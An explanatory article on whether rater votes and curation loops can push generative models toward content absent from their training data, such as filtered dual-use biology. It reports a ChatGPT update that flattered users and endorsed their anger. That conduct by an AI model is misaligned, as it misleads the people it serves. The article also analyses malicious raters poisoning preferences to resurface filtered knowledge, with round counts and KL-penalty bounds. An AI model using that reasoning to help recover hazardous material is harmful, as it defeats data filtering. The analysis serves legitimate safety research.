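# How rater populations can steer generative models toward content absent from training data

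## Generative models, raters and the loop that joins them

A generative model is a computer system trained on a large collection of examples to produce new text, images or other content. People who use or test the model often judge its output by picking the better of two answers, clicking a thumbs-up, or keeping one image out of four. Developers then use these judgments to change what the model produces. The people who judge, and any AI systems that judge in their place, are the model's rater population, or rater pool.

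Raters can make a chatbot politer or a picture prettier. It is harder to settle whether they can bring out something that the training data never contained. The question matters for safety because researchers have tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of models by keeping it out of the data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents on dual-use biology (which could help a weapon-maker as well as a doctor) from a large body of text, then trained language models from scratch on the rest. They hypothesized that an attacker would find it much harder to get harmful behavior out of a model that had never learned the material.

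Suppose a company puts such a model into a chat product, and thousands of people vote on its answers every day. Many of them favor answers that come closer to the missing biology, whether deliberately or not. The company trains the model on the votes, collects votes on the new answers, and trains it again. Can repeating this process bring the missing biology back?

Whether raters can steer a generative model toward content absent from its training data depends a good deal on what their votes change. Votes supply no subject knowledge, and raters can only rank what the model has already written, which suggests that they cannot. But models routinely write sentences that appear nowhere in their data, and a mild preference applied over many rounds can move a population far from its starting point, as dog breeding shows.

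### A model as a learned distribution

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the developer adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers inside it) so that the model gives high probability to each token that came next in the training text. To generate text, a program draws one token from the model's probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. The model therefore defines a probability for every possible passage, though for most passages it is tiny. The same prompt can yield different answers, so raters can choose between them.

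Image generators use a network to turn random numbers into a picture. In a generative adversarial network, or GAN, one network makes images while another learns to tell them from real ones, and the two improve in turns. A diffusion model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step. An image generator's latent space is the space of its possible inputs. Every point in it corresponds to a picture, including many that nobody has seen.

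Data filtering means removing unwanted material from the training data so that the model does not learn it. Software does most of the sorting because the collections contain hundreds of millions of documents.

O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to extract a list of technical terms from 24,453 documents on the topic, then checked each training document against the list. The stricter version of their filter removed every document that contained enough of the terms to be flagged, which was 8.42% of the pretraining documents. The milder version differed only in the last stage of training, where it kept flagged documents that a small classifier classified as harmless.

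The loop between model and raters follows the same steps for every kind of model. The model generates candidates, the raters judge them, and their judgments lead to a change in the input to a fixed model, the model's weights, or the next model's training data. Then generation begins again.

### Searching inside a fixed model

An evolutionary search keeps a population of candidates, discards the weaker ones, and replaces them by recombining and slightly altering the survivors. A formula usually scores the candidates, but in interactive evolution people judge them instead. This helps when nobody can write a formula for the quality being sought, such as beauty or likeness to a remembered face.

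Bontrager, Lin and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Interactive Evolution*, combined this old technique with a trained generator. They trained separate GANs on faces, shoes and chairs, then left the networks unchanged. Each image is generated from 20 input numbers. The user looks at 20 images and clicks the ones with promising traits. The program keeps those and makes offspring by taking each input number at random from one of two chosen parents. It also adds at least two random images to keep introducing new features. Random changes, or mutations, occur about half the time, and the user sets their size with a slider.

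The rater controls which images breed and how much their offspring vary. These choices change only the list of numbers fed to the network, so the generator stays the same for the next user. The search still differs from ordinary sampling. Bontrager and colleagues point out that repeated mixing and mutation produce inputs unlike those the network received in training, and they suspect this is why visual flaws build up in long runs.

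A group can steer the same kind of search. In *Collaborative Interactive Evolution of Art in the Latent Space* (Hall and Yaman, 2024), five people scored 15 images from 1 to 10 in each of 25 generations. An image's average score set its chance of becoming a parent, so no single rater could choose a parent outright. *Diffusion Crossover* (Kumada, Hiwa and Hiroyasu, 2026) applies the technique to diffusion models by recording the random noise that enters at each step of making an image, then blending the noise records of two images that the user has picked.

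The effect reaches other users only through a shared archive. *The Emergence of Canalization and Evolvability in an Open-Ended, Interactive Evolutionary System* (2017) describes Picbreeder, a website where people breed images and publish the results as starting points for others. Picbreeder evolves small networks that draw the images and does not use a large trained generator. Artbreeder applies the same idea to GAN images, and according to *The power of pictures* (2020), some images go viral and spread their "DNA" through the whole collection. A user who starts from a published image, rather than from random numbers, inherits every choice that went into it.

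The raters here don't have to be human either. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) uses an AI model that can read images, instead of a Picbreeder user, to pick the parents.

### Changing the weights with votes

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains the model itself toward outputs that raters prefer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors first wrote good answers to sample prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked sets of four to nine model answers to the same prompt, and the team used the rankings to train a separate network, the reward model. In the last step, with no further labeling by contractors, the language model answered prompts,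 the reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm adjusted the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score. Training adjusts the model until the gap between two answers' scores reflects how likely a rater is to prefer one over the other. If the scores are equal, the rater is equally likely to choose either answer, and as the gap widens, the rater becomes almost certain to choose the higher-scoring one. The model can score any number of answers that no person has read, but its scores may mean little for kinds of answers unlike those it learned from.

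Developers guard against this with a penalty. They keep a frozen copy of the model from before preference training, called the reference model, and subtract reward when the trained model is much more likely to give an answer than the reference model is. The average of this discrepancy over the trained model's own answers is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) write in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty keeps the model in the region where the reward model is accurate and preserves variety, so that the model does not collapse into a single high-scoring reply. The penalty also matters for the missing biology, because it is far larger for making a nearly impossible answer common than for making a common answer slightly more common.

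Rafailov and colleagues then removed the need for a separate reward model. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), raises the probability of the preferred answer in each pair relative to the other, with larger corrections where the model currently ranks the two wrongly. DPO has the same objective as RLHF and still uses the reference model.

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) loosened the requirements further in *KTO*. Their method, Kahneman-Tversky optimization, needs only a yes or no on a single answer, so developers can use it where nobody has compared two answers side by side. Its name and mathematics come from the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people weigh gains and losses.

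Such clicks already shape widely used products. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model that predicts whether a user will give an answer a "Love" reaction. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to ChatGPT for which the company added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to its reward signals. The updated model flattered people and endorsed their doubts and anger. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after release and thought the clicks, along with other changes made at the same time, had probably amplified the problem.

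The episode illustrates how a rater's position differs from an Artbreeder user's. A rater in preference training controls one click or one ranking and usually never learns its effect. Training on the ratings changes the model's weights, so everyone who uses the model gets the new behavior, including people who never rated anything. Correcting a chatbot in the middle of a conversation does not itself change the weights. The model may do better while the correction is in its context, but *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) observes that the improvement disappears once the feedback is gone, unless someone trains the model on it.

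The InstructGPT contractors wrote answers as well as ranking them, and written answers add their writers' knowledge to the training data. If a model whose original training data had been filtered to remove biology relearned it from answers that raters wrote, that would not be evidence that rankings alone could have the same effect.

### Retraining on what people keep

Raters can also influence a model whose developer never asked for their opinion. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) use the example of Midjourney, an image service that offers four pictures for each prompt and lets the user request a larger version of a favorite. The public dataset JourneyDB collected those enlarged pictures, and anyone who trains a new model on such a dataset trains it on the users' choices. This is an example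 of curation, in which people choose some of a model's outputs and those outputs become training data for the next version.

In the training step, the model only learns to imitate the pictures that users chose. There is no reward model, and the three pictures that the user passed over are not used. Even so, Ferbach and colleagues prove that repeated rounds push a model toward what the choosers like, much as RLHF would. The procedure does not penalize distance from a reference model. The closest substitute is a share of original data mixed into every round. A company that had filtered its first training set would also have to filter each later one, because the curated outputs become new training data.

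Raters control which outputs survive, and they can also add content of their own by editing outputs or, in the case of contractors, writing answers. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) counts editing and reposting as curation, alongside selecting and rating. Its model also lets raters' taste drift toward whatever the system has been showing them. The effects persist in every successor model and spread beyond one company. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) analyzes the case in which outputs that people curated for one model enter another model's training data, so that the choices of one service's users affect the users of another.

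In practice, developers combine the methods. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta took the chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger through 15 versions. The main reward came from the preferences of trained annotators. Meta also used predictions of whether a user would give a thumbs-up or keep talking to help select which of the model's own answers went into the next round of training data. Each cycle then combined imitation of the chosen answers, DPO and reinforcement learning, so votes shaped both the training data and the reward.

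### Honest raters and malicious ones

One way a rater population can be wrong for a model's users is by being unrepresentative, with raters who vote honestly but have different preferences from the users. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their procedure fitted the model to "a specific group of people", mostly their contractors and researchers. The contractors had passed a screening test and worked on material that was over 96% English. They also judged answers to prompts that other people had written, and could misread what those people wanted.

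A rater pool can become lopsided without anyone making a hiring decision. Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, consider what happens when people with different politics choose different chatbots and each company trains on feedback from its own customers. The make-up of each chatbot's users then influences how its model behaves.

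A malicious pool contains people, or accounts they control, who choose outputs to cause harm, regardless of their own preferences. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) examines the case in which such people curate the data and their selections conflict with what ordinary users prefer. Corrupting the ratings or comparisons used to train a model is called preference poisoning.

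A single vote seldom shows whether the rater is honest or malicious. A biology teacher who enjoys a detailed answer about a virus and a person who wants a weapon may vote the same way on the same reply. Over thousands of votes, the two groups have different effects. Honest raters have varied tastes that partly cancel out, and they have no reason to hide. Malicious raters can agree on a target, write prompts that lead to it, and change tactics when the developer notices. Recruiting more widely partly corrects an unrepresentative pool, but it does much less against malicious raters, who can sign up along with everyone else.

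## What "absent from training data" can mean

Most of what a generative model produces is absent from its training data in some sense. If someone asks a chatbot for a birthday message to a colleague called Ingrid who keeps bees, the reply will very likely be a string of words that nobody has written before, and this worries nobody. The biology that O'Brien and colleagues filtered out of the training data is absent in a different sense. Showing that raters can bring out new birthday messages does little to show whether they can bring out that biology.

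### Four senses of absence

In the weakest sense, "absent from training data" means that the data does not contain an exact item, such as a particular sentence or photograph, though it may contain thousands of similar ones.

A combination is absent when the data contains its parts but never together. A collection might hold many photographs of giraffes and many woodcuts of other animals, but no woodcut of a giraffe.

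A whole category can also be absent. If an image generator is trained only on human faces, its training data contains no giraffes or other animals.

In the strongest sense, information is absent if it is not in the training data and no one could work it out from that data. An unpublished measurement in a laboratory notebook and a stranger's PIN are examples.

Removing a category does not always remove the information. If a developer deletes every page that mentions 37 × 43, a model that has learned to multiply can still arrive at 1,591. Similarly, the proof of a theorem may follow from textbook axioms even if nobody has ever written it down. A stronger model may also derive information that a weaker one cannot derive from the same documents. A developer who filters data therefore seldom knows that the information is gone in the strict sense, and can usually show only that a particular model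 fails to recover it with a given amount of effort.

Absence is hard to define even for an exact item. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained a language model and collected 50-token passages from its training data that it could complete word for word when given the first half. They then deleted every exact copy of those passages and trained a new model from scratch, which still completed about 40% of them. Near-duplicates and shorter fragments remained in the data, and some passages, such as counting sequences, were regular enough for a model to continue without memorization. A stricter filter that also removed partial matches reduced the figure to about 1%.

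Liu and colleagues then built training sets that shared no long run of words with a target text, yet a model trained on them could reproduce it. One method was to train on many short, overlapping pieces of the text. Someone must already have the whole text to cut it up this way, so the information was in the training data, but in a form that the usual test for copies does not catch.

### Which data?

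A model has several training sets, and content may be missing from one but present in another. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early OpenAI experiment by Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), used three in sequence for its story-writing tasks. The team started with a version of GPT-2 trained on WebText, a collection of web pages. They then trained it further on BookCorpus, a collection of self-published novels. Further training on a smaller, chosen dataset is called fine-tuning. Finally, they collected human comparisons of the model's continuations.

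Preference data complicates the meaning of "absent" because the model wrote the answers in it. If the model produces something new and a rater votes for it, it enters the preference data, and curation can then put it in the next model's main training set. Anyone who claims that raters brought out absent content therefore has to specify which data it was absent from, and when. For the filtered biology model, the useful meaning is that the material was in none of the data the developers used before the first vote. Users can also supply a fact in the prompt, whether or not it was in the model's training data.

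### Rare content is present content

People often call something absent when it is only rare. Rare content is much easier for raters to bring out, because the model already produces it now and then.

Offensive language is a well-measured example. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) ran an automated scorer over WebText and rated 4.3% of the documents as toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion. They then generated text from five language models without a prompt, and each model could be expected to produce at least one toxic passage within 100 attempts. GPT-1 took the fewest attempts. It was trained on BookCorpus, and the scorer marked 9.1% of a sample of BookCorpus sentences as toxic. The two percentages are not strictly comparable, since one counts documents and the other sentences, but they fit the expectation that a model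 produces more of the content that is more common in its training data.

At a rate of 4%, a rater who reads 100 outputs will see about four examples, which is plenty to vote on.

### Absent content still has some probability

A language model does not assign zero probability to text that its data lacks. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary (50,257 of them in GPT-2) and converts the scores into probabilities with a function called softmax. Softmax raises the constant *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total. Since *e* to any power is positive, no token gets exactly zero. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the steps:

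p(x₁ … xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

The support of a model is the set of outputs to which it gives a probability above zero. A language model gives every possible next token a positive probability, and the probability of a string is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the model's support is every possible string, including the stranger's PIN and the missing biology. In this sense, a model can trivially produce any content absent from its training data.

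The systems people use can often produce fewer strings than the underlying model. Sampling from the full list of tokens occasionally picks a very odd one, so many programs exclude the least likely tokens. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) describes the general method, which is to choose a set of allowed tokens at each step, set the probability of all others to zero, and rescale the allowed tokens' probabilities to add up to one. Top-k sampling allows the k likeliest tokens. Top-p sampling allows the smallest set whose total probability reaches a chosen level, such as 90%. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023) examines another version, which drops every token whose probability is below a threshold. Any of these methods makes some strings impossible to generate. Raters who see only truncated samples cannot vote for those strings, at least until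 training has raised the missing tokens above the cutoff.

Even without truncation, the probabilities can be extremely small. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) tested four books published after the models' training as a control. The researchers recovered boilerplate and popular quotations, which the models had presumably learned elsewhere, but no text unique to any of the four. To register chance generation of text from outside the training data, they had to lower their threshold to around 10⁻¹⁴ percent, or one in ten thousand trillion. At that probability, a service that produced a billion samples a day would average one hit every 27,000 years or so.

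That figure is for reproducing one passage word for word. A rater who wants only its content would accept any of a huge number of paraphrases, and their combined probability may be far higher. How much higher depends on whether the model can work out the content from what it has learned, which is the issue in the fourth sense of absence.

### What a network can draw

People make a different mistake with image generators when they cite experiments on GANs as proof that a model contains more than its data. A GAN turns a short list of numbers into a much longer list of pixel values, so it cannot produce most pixel grids exactly. Researchers nevertheless found that GANs could come surprisingly close to pictures quite unlike their training data. Most of these experiments date from 2019 to 2022 and used generators that are now outdated, but people still cite them.

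The best-known example is *Image2StyleGAN*. Abdal, Qin and Wonka (2019) tried to make StyleGAN, a generator trained on human faces, reproduce 25 pictures of faces, cats, dogs, cars and paintings. For each picture, their program repeatedly adjusted the generator's input numbers to bring the output closer to the target. It never changed the generator's weights.

The method failed with StyleGAN's ordinary input. StyleGAN normally converts its random input into a list of 512 numbers and feeds the same list into each of its 18 layers. Abdal and colleagues gave each layer its own list, which made 9,216 adjustable numbers, and the face generator then produced recognizable cats, dogs, cars and paintings. These images needed inputs far from normal. The distance from the input for an average face was about 31 for real faces, 71 for cats, 83 for cars and 104 for paintings.

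The generator had not learned a hidden representation of cars. Blending the inputs for two faces gave a smooth series of faces, but blending the inputs for different kinds of pictures gave poor images with visible outlines of human faces. Abdal and colleagues guessed that the early layers still produced a face and that the later layers painted over it. Wulff and Torralba (2020), in *Improving Inversion and Generation Diversity in StyleGAN using a Gaussianized Latent Space*, agreed that the extended input could produce "virtually any image", but they described the regions where such pictures lie as unstable and found mostly noise halfway between a car and a face.

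Interactive evolution makes progress when some offspring are slightly closer to what the user wants. If the inputs near one that generates a car mostly produce noise, raters have no series of gradually more car-like pictures to follow.

Inputs that look like ordinary random samples can also make a generator produce images from outside its training data, which answers the objection that nobody would ever sample the extended input. In *Adversarial Out-domain Examples for Generative Models*, Pasquini, Mingione and Bernaschi (2019) used ordinary inputs of 100 to 512 numbers. They searched for inputs that would make small generators reproduce 128 pictures from unrelated datasets, and added a penalty to keep the numbers looking like normal random ones. Between 99% and 100% of the inputs passed a statistical test for this, so a website that checked its users' inputs in that way would have let nearly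 all of them through. The attack failed on a generator trained on colored digits, which had little variety to work with, and some GANs of another design resisted it.

"Statistically ordinary" here describes only how the numbers in the list are spread, not their order. The test would also pass the same numbers shuffled, though a shuffled list would presumably give an ordinary picture. The input is special because of its arrangement, which a random draw has practically no chance of producing.

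Zhu, Wu and colleagues showed the same gap in a diffusion model trained only on dog faces (*Discovery and Expansion of New Domains within Diffusion Models*, 2023). They ran the model backwards on pictures of human faces, churches and galaxies, which turned each picture into noise. Running it forwards from that noise, without adding randomness, reproduced the picture. But when they started from fresh random noise, as anyone using the model would, they always got dogs. Adding randomness during generation also pulled a human face gradually toward a dog.

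A similar result holds for language models. According to *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025), a single trained input vector can make an unchanged language model write out a chosen text of up to 1,568 tokens, or nearly 800 tokens of random words. No training set contains those random words in that order, so the sequence came from the vector, which the researchers had trained on that text.

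In all of these experiments, someone already had the target and could measure how to change each number to get closer to it. A rater can only pick the best of a handful of candidates. If the network can draw something, then a suitable input exists. Raters may still not find it, because their search starts from ordinary outputs and is guided only by their choices.

The first claim can fail even when the training data covers the content's category well. In *Comparing the latent space of generative models*, Asperti and Tonelli (2022) tried to reproduce real celebrity portraits with extreme features, such as unusual poses or lighting, using a StyleGAN trained on a polished selection from the same collection. The average error was almost ten times as large as for faces the generator had made, and the reconstructions looked more conventional than the originals. They concluded that many real faces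 lie outside what this generator can produce from its ordinary inputs.

### Three hard cases

An accident in OpenAI's GPT-2 experiment can look like a case of feedback creating forbidden content. One task was to continue a story in a positive and happy way, and the instructions told raters to treat sexually explicit continuations as strongly negative. Then a programming change reversed the sign of the reward, so training pushed the model toward whatever the raters liked least. Ziegler and colleagues note that this would usually have produced gibberish, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so the model still wrote natural language. It soon wrote only explicit text, however innocent the opening. The team was asleep and found out after the run had finished. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019) suggests that letting any rater stop the training could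 have prevented this.

The content was not absent in any of the four senses. The scorer that Gehman and colleagues used marked 4.4% of WebText documents as sexual, a label that also covers milder material. BookCorpus probably had a higher proportion of sexual content. In *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research*, Bandy and Vincent (2021) found that romance made up 26.1% of the books, and that a sample of sentences containing words from a list of obscenities included pornographic dialogue. The accident is therefore good evidence that feedback can make rare content the only thing a model produces, even when every rater votes honestly against it, but it is not evidence about content that was never in the training data.

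A known animal in an unseen style is harder to classify. If the data has giraffes and woodcuts but no woodcut giraffes, a woodcut giraffe is an absent combination. If it has no woodcuts at all, the style is an absent category, although a model might still get near it from ink drawings and other images with heavy black lines. Abdal and colleagues applied a painting's colors and textures to a face by feeding the numbers that encoded the painting into the later layers of their face generator. When they tried this on pictures of things other than faces, the shapes were distorted. At least for that generator, applying a new style to a familiar shape seems easier than producing an unfamiliar shape, though the researchers supplied the painting that provided the style.

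Researchers have also used an invented animal to test malicious raters. Whether raters can be wrong about such an animal depends on who invented it. If raters keep choosing the pictures that look strangest to them, they may arrive after many rounds at a striped creature with six legs. The training data contained the creature's parts but not their combination, and the raters can't be wrong about it because it doesn't exist. But if a novelist has already settled the animal's name, diet and habitat in a private notebook, those details are absent information, and raters who haven't read the notebook can't tell a right answer from a wrong one. The same is true of a missing fact about a virus, except that an experiment can also check it. Votes can favor the correct version only if some of the raters know it, can test it, or can recognize it when it appears.

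## How far votes alone can move a model

Raters can only rank what a model has already written, so their votes seem only to reweight what it already does. If so, each round of voting multiplies an output's probability by some factor, and the missing biology stays missing unless the factors are very large or there are very many rounds.

RLHF and curation both have exact formulas for these factors, at least in idealized form, so the argument can be quantified.

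### The reweighting formula for RLHF

For each prompt, RLHF looks for the model that maximizes

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the model in training, π_ref is the reference model, KL is the divergence between them, and β sets how heavily the penalty weighs. The problem has an exact solution:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The left side is the best model's probability of giving answer y to prompt x. On the right, π_ref(y | x) is the reference model's probability of the same answer, r(x, y) is the reward model's score for that answer, and exp means *e* raised to the power in brackets. Dividing by Z(x), the sum of π_ref × exp(r/β) over all possible answers, makes the new probabilities add up to one.

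*EXACT* (2026) derives the solution as follows. At the best solution, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the total, so the gain per unit of added probability must be the same for every answer. That gain is r − β × (ln(π/π_ref) + 1). Setting it equal to a constant and solving for π gives the formula.

Z(x) cancels out of the ratio between the probabilities of two answers to the same prompt. If one answer scores 2 points more than the other and β is 0.5, training multiplies the ratio of its probability to the other's by *e*⁴, or about 55. Two answers with equal scores keep the ratio they had before training.

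*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the reference model as a prior belief and exp(r/β) as the evidence that updates it. Strong evidence can overturn a very low prior, but not a prior of zero. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the model hardly moves when β is very large, and it concentrates on the highest-scoring answers within the reference model's support as β approaches zero.

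A language model sampled without truncation gives every possible string some probability, so the formula doesn't rule out the missing biology. But an answer that starts at a probability of one in a billion must score about 20.7 × β above everything else to reach one half, because 20.7 is the natural logarithm of a billion.

Real training only approximates this solution. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that the usual algorithms optimize stand-ins for the objective. The formula is the same whether the reward comes from human preferences or from a program that checks answers, so experiments with automatic checkers are also relevant to what votes can do.

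### Picking one output out of several

Ferbach and colleagues derive a similar rule for curation. In each round, the model produces K independent samples, a rater picks one, and the next model learns to imitate the picks. The rater picks each of the K samples with probability proportional to *e* raised to the power of its rating.

Take one particular picture, x. It can turn up in any of the K places, each time with probability p(x), the current model's probability of producing it. Once there, it competes with K − 1 other samples. The places are all alike, so its chance of being the pick is K times the chance for a single place:

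p_new(x) = p(x) × H(x)

H(x) = average of K × exp(r(x)) / (exp(r(x)) + exp(r(x₁)) + … + exp(r(x_K₋₁)))

The average is over the other samples, x₁ to x_K₋₁, that might appear beside the picture. The fraction, without the K in front, is the picture's chance of being chosen once it has appeared. That chance is always below 1, so H is always below K. When people choose one picture out of four, no picture can become more than four times as common in a single round, however strongly they prefer it. If exp(r) is 2 for one picture and 1 for each of the other three, the factor is 8/5, or 1.6. If exp(r) for that one picture rises to 100, the factor is about 3.9.

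As K grows very large, the rule approaches the RLHF formula. Then t rounds of picking have the same effect as one run of RLHF with β = 1/t, so adding rounds is equivalent to weakening the penalty.

Ferbach and colleagues then prove that if the rounds go on forever, the model converges to its own first version, restricted to the outputs that raters like best. All lower-rated outputs disappear, and the best-rated ones keep their original relative proportions.

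The theorem assumes that the model has unlimited capacity, so each new version can match the picks exactly. Real networks can't, because training on one output also shifts the probability of similar ones. The theorem also assumes that training uses only curated samples, that the raters' taste stays fixed, and that the first model gives positive probability to outputs with the top rating.

The proof shows that the average of exp(r) rises in every round by an amount that depends on how much the ratings vary. The model keeps changing until raters rate all its outputs equally.

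In one experiment, an image generator trained on the 50,000 training pictures of CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten equal classes, made 50,000 new pictures in each round. An image classifier that favored airplanes stood in for the raters, and the 2,500 pictures it selected became the next training set. Over ten rounds, the output collapsed to airplanes. Because one in ten of the original pictures already showed an airplane, this is good evidence that curation amplifies common content but little evidence about its effect on absent content.

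The theorem limits the model to outputs that its first version could already reach. People often find this reassuring, but while the limit is a real barrier for an image generator that can't draw most pictures, it is a weak one for a language model, which can produce almost any text. If raters like the missing biology best, then under the theorem they eventually get it. The theorem gives no time limit, however, and it assumes infinitely many samples in each round.

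The raters need not agree. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, let two groups with different tastes take turns choosing, in random order. Under certain conditions the model settled on a mixture of both groups' favorites, and each group's share of the mixture came close to its share of the choices when neither group much liked the other's favorites. A group can get its share only if the first model gives its favorites a positive probability.

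### What original data in the mix changes

Developers can dilute the effect of votes by mixing original data into every round. Picking one of K samples multiplies an output's probability by at most K. If original data makes up a share α of each training set, the probability grows by a factor of at most about K × (1 − α) per round. With four samples per choice, growth can continue only if the share of original data is below 75%.

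Above that threshold, Ferbach and colleagues prove that no output's probability can exceed a fixed multiple of its probability under the original distribution. With four samples per choice and 80% original data, the multiple is four, so an output that started at one in a billion never rises above four in a billion, however many rounds follow. Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, find the same threshold, (K − 1)/K, when raters can be inconsistent and differ from one another. Above it, the loop settles on a single outcome that is stable under small changes in the raters' preferences.

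A smaller share of original data slows the process but doesn't guarantee a low ceiling. With half original data, an output can still become roughly twice as common in each round. Ferbach and colleagues also ran their image generator with two-thirds original data, this time favoring pictures that the classifier was confident about. The ten classes stayed about equally common, while the average rating rose and then leveled off. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* reports that a limited amount of real data did not protect against malicious choices.

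The ceiling is good news for data filtering, but only if the developer keeps the share of filtered original data high in every round.

### Starting from one in a billion

Suppose a filtered model, given suitable prompts, writes a usable piece of the missing biology once in a billion answers, counting every possible wording. Raters see four answers at a time and always pick the biology when it appears. The company then retrains the model only on the answers the raters picked.

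Each round can at most quadruple the probability. Since 4¹⁴ is about 268 million and 4¹⁵ is about 1.07 billion, the content needs at least 15 rounds to become common. An output that survives 15 rounds of four-way choices has in effect been chosen from 1.07 billion outputs. With these perfect raters, the share after t rounds is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^(4ᵗ).

| Rounds completed | Share of answers with the content |
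|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| 5 | about 1 in 980,000 |
| 10 | about 1 in 950 |
| 13 | 6.5% |
| 14 | 24% |
| 15 | 66% |

A developer who read a hundred answers after each round would probably notice nothing for the first ten rounds, and would then have only a few rounds to react. Milder preferences slow the process, so at a factor of 1.6 per round, the same billionfold increase takes 45 rounds.

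Counting information gives the same answer. A bit is the amount of information in a yes-or-no answer when yes and no are equally likely. Singling out one possibility in a billion takes about 30 bits, since 2³⁰ is about 1.07 billion. A choice among four options carries at most 2 bits, so singling out that possibility takes at least 15 such choices. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down carries at most 1 bit. *STRIDE* (2026) derives this 1-bit limit from the general rule that a reward can't convey more information than its entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the reward is.

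Real training runs collect far more than 30 bits. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* estimates that reinforcement learning yields a roughly constant number of bits per attempt, regardless of the attempt's length. At one bit each, the 5.3 million attempts used to train the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero would yield 5.3 million bits. A shortage of votes is therefore unlikely to be the reason if votes fail to bring back the missing biology.

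### What the KL penalty allows

The KL penalty in RLHF looks like a stronger safeguard, and the least it can charge for a given change is easy to calculate. Let c be the reference model's probability of producing the content in any form, and let ρ be the probability after training. The smallest possible KL divergence is

KL = ρ × ln(ρ/c) + (1 − ρ) × ln((1 − ρ)/(1 − c))

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, prove that the cheapest way to make the change is to raise all acceptable answers by one common factor and lower all the others by another. For content that goes from one in a billion to one half, the formula gives

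0.5 × ln(500,000,000) + 0.5 × ln(0.5) ≈ 10.0 − 0.3 = 9.7 nats

A nat is a unit of information like the bit, based on natural logarithms, and equals about 1.44 bits.

Real runs have diverged much further than that. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), from Anthropic, reports a divergence that typically stayed below 100 nats and a penalty of only 0.001 points of reward per nat. At that rate, the penalty for 9.7 nats is about a hundredth of a point. On the scale of Anthropic's reward model, a one-point lead means that raters prefer an answer 73% of the time. If all other answers scored the same, a predicted preference of 51% for the biology would outweigh the penalty. The Anthropic team suspected that the penalty might be unnecessary.

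In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton set the penalty to zero in most of their reinforcement learning runs. When they used one, it affected answer quality much as stopping training early would. Some teams adjust β during training to hold the divergence closer to a chosen value, a practice that *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) describes as common.

Even a tight limit on KL divergence would do little to keep the content out of a small share of answers. Raising its frequency from one in a billion to one in a hundred makes it ten million times more common, yet the minimum divergence under the formula is only 0.15 nats. The divergence is small because it is an average over all of the model's answers, and 99% of them barely change. Gao and colleagues make the related point that a very small but well-aimed change could alter a model's behavior substantially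 while keeping KL divergence low.

A large KL divergence doesn't prove that rare content has surfaced, either. Gao and colleagues also tested best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and a reward model keeps the highest-scoring one. They put the divergence at about 6 nats for n = 1,000 and about 10 nats for n = 60,000, using the formula ln(n) − (n − 1)/n. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that this formula gives an upper limit, so the true divergence can be lower. Ten nats is more than the 9.7 in the example, but only about one in 17,000 batches of 60,000 answers would contain a one-in-a-billion answer. Reinforcement learning needed an even larger KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement.

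### Raters can't choose what they never see

The calculations so far assume that the model produces every possible answer in exact proportion to its probability, but real raters see a finite sample. In the first round of the example, the company would need about a billion answers to expect one with the biology, which means about 250 million four-way choices. The minimum of 15 choices counts only those the winner takes part in, out of about 358 million in the whole tournament.

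With a more realistic sample, such as the 50,000 pictures per round in the CIFAR-10 experiment, the chance that a one-in-a-billion output appears in the first round is 1 in 20,000. If it doesn't appear, nobody can vote for it, and the next model isn't trained to make it more likely. The same problem affects RLHF. The reward model might give the biology a high score, but during training it scores only the answers that the language model writes.

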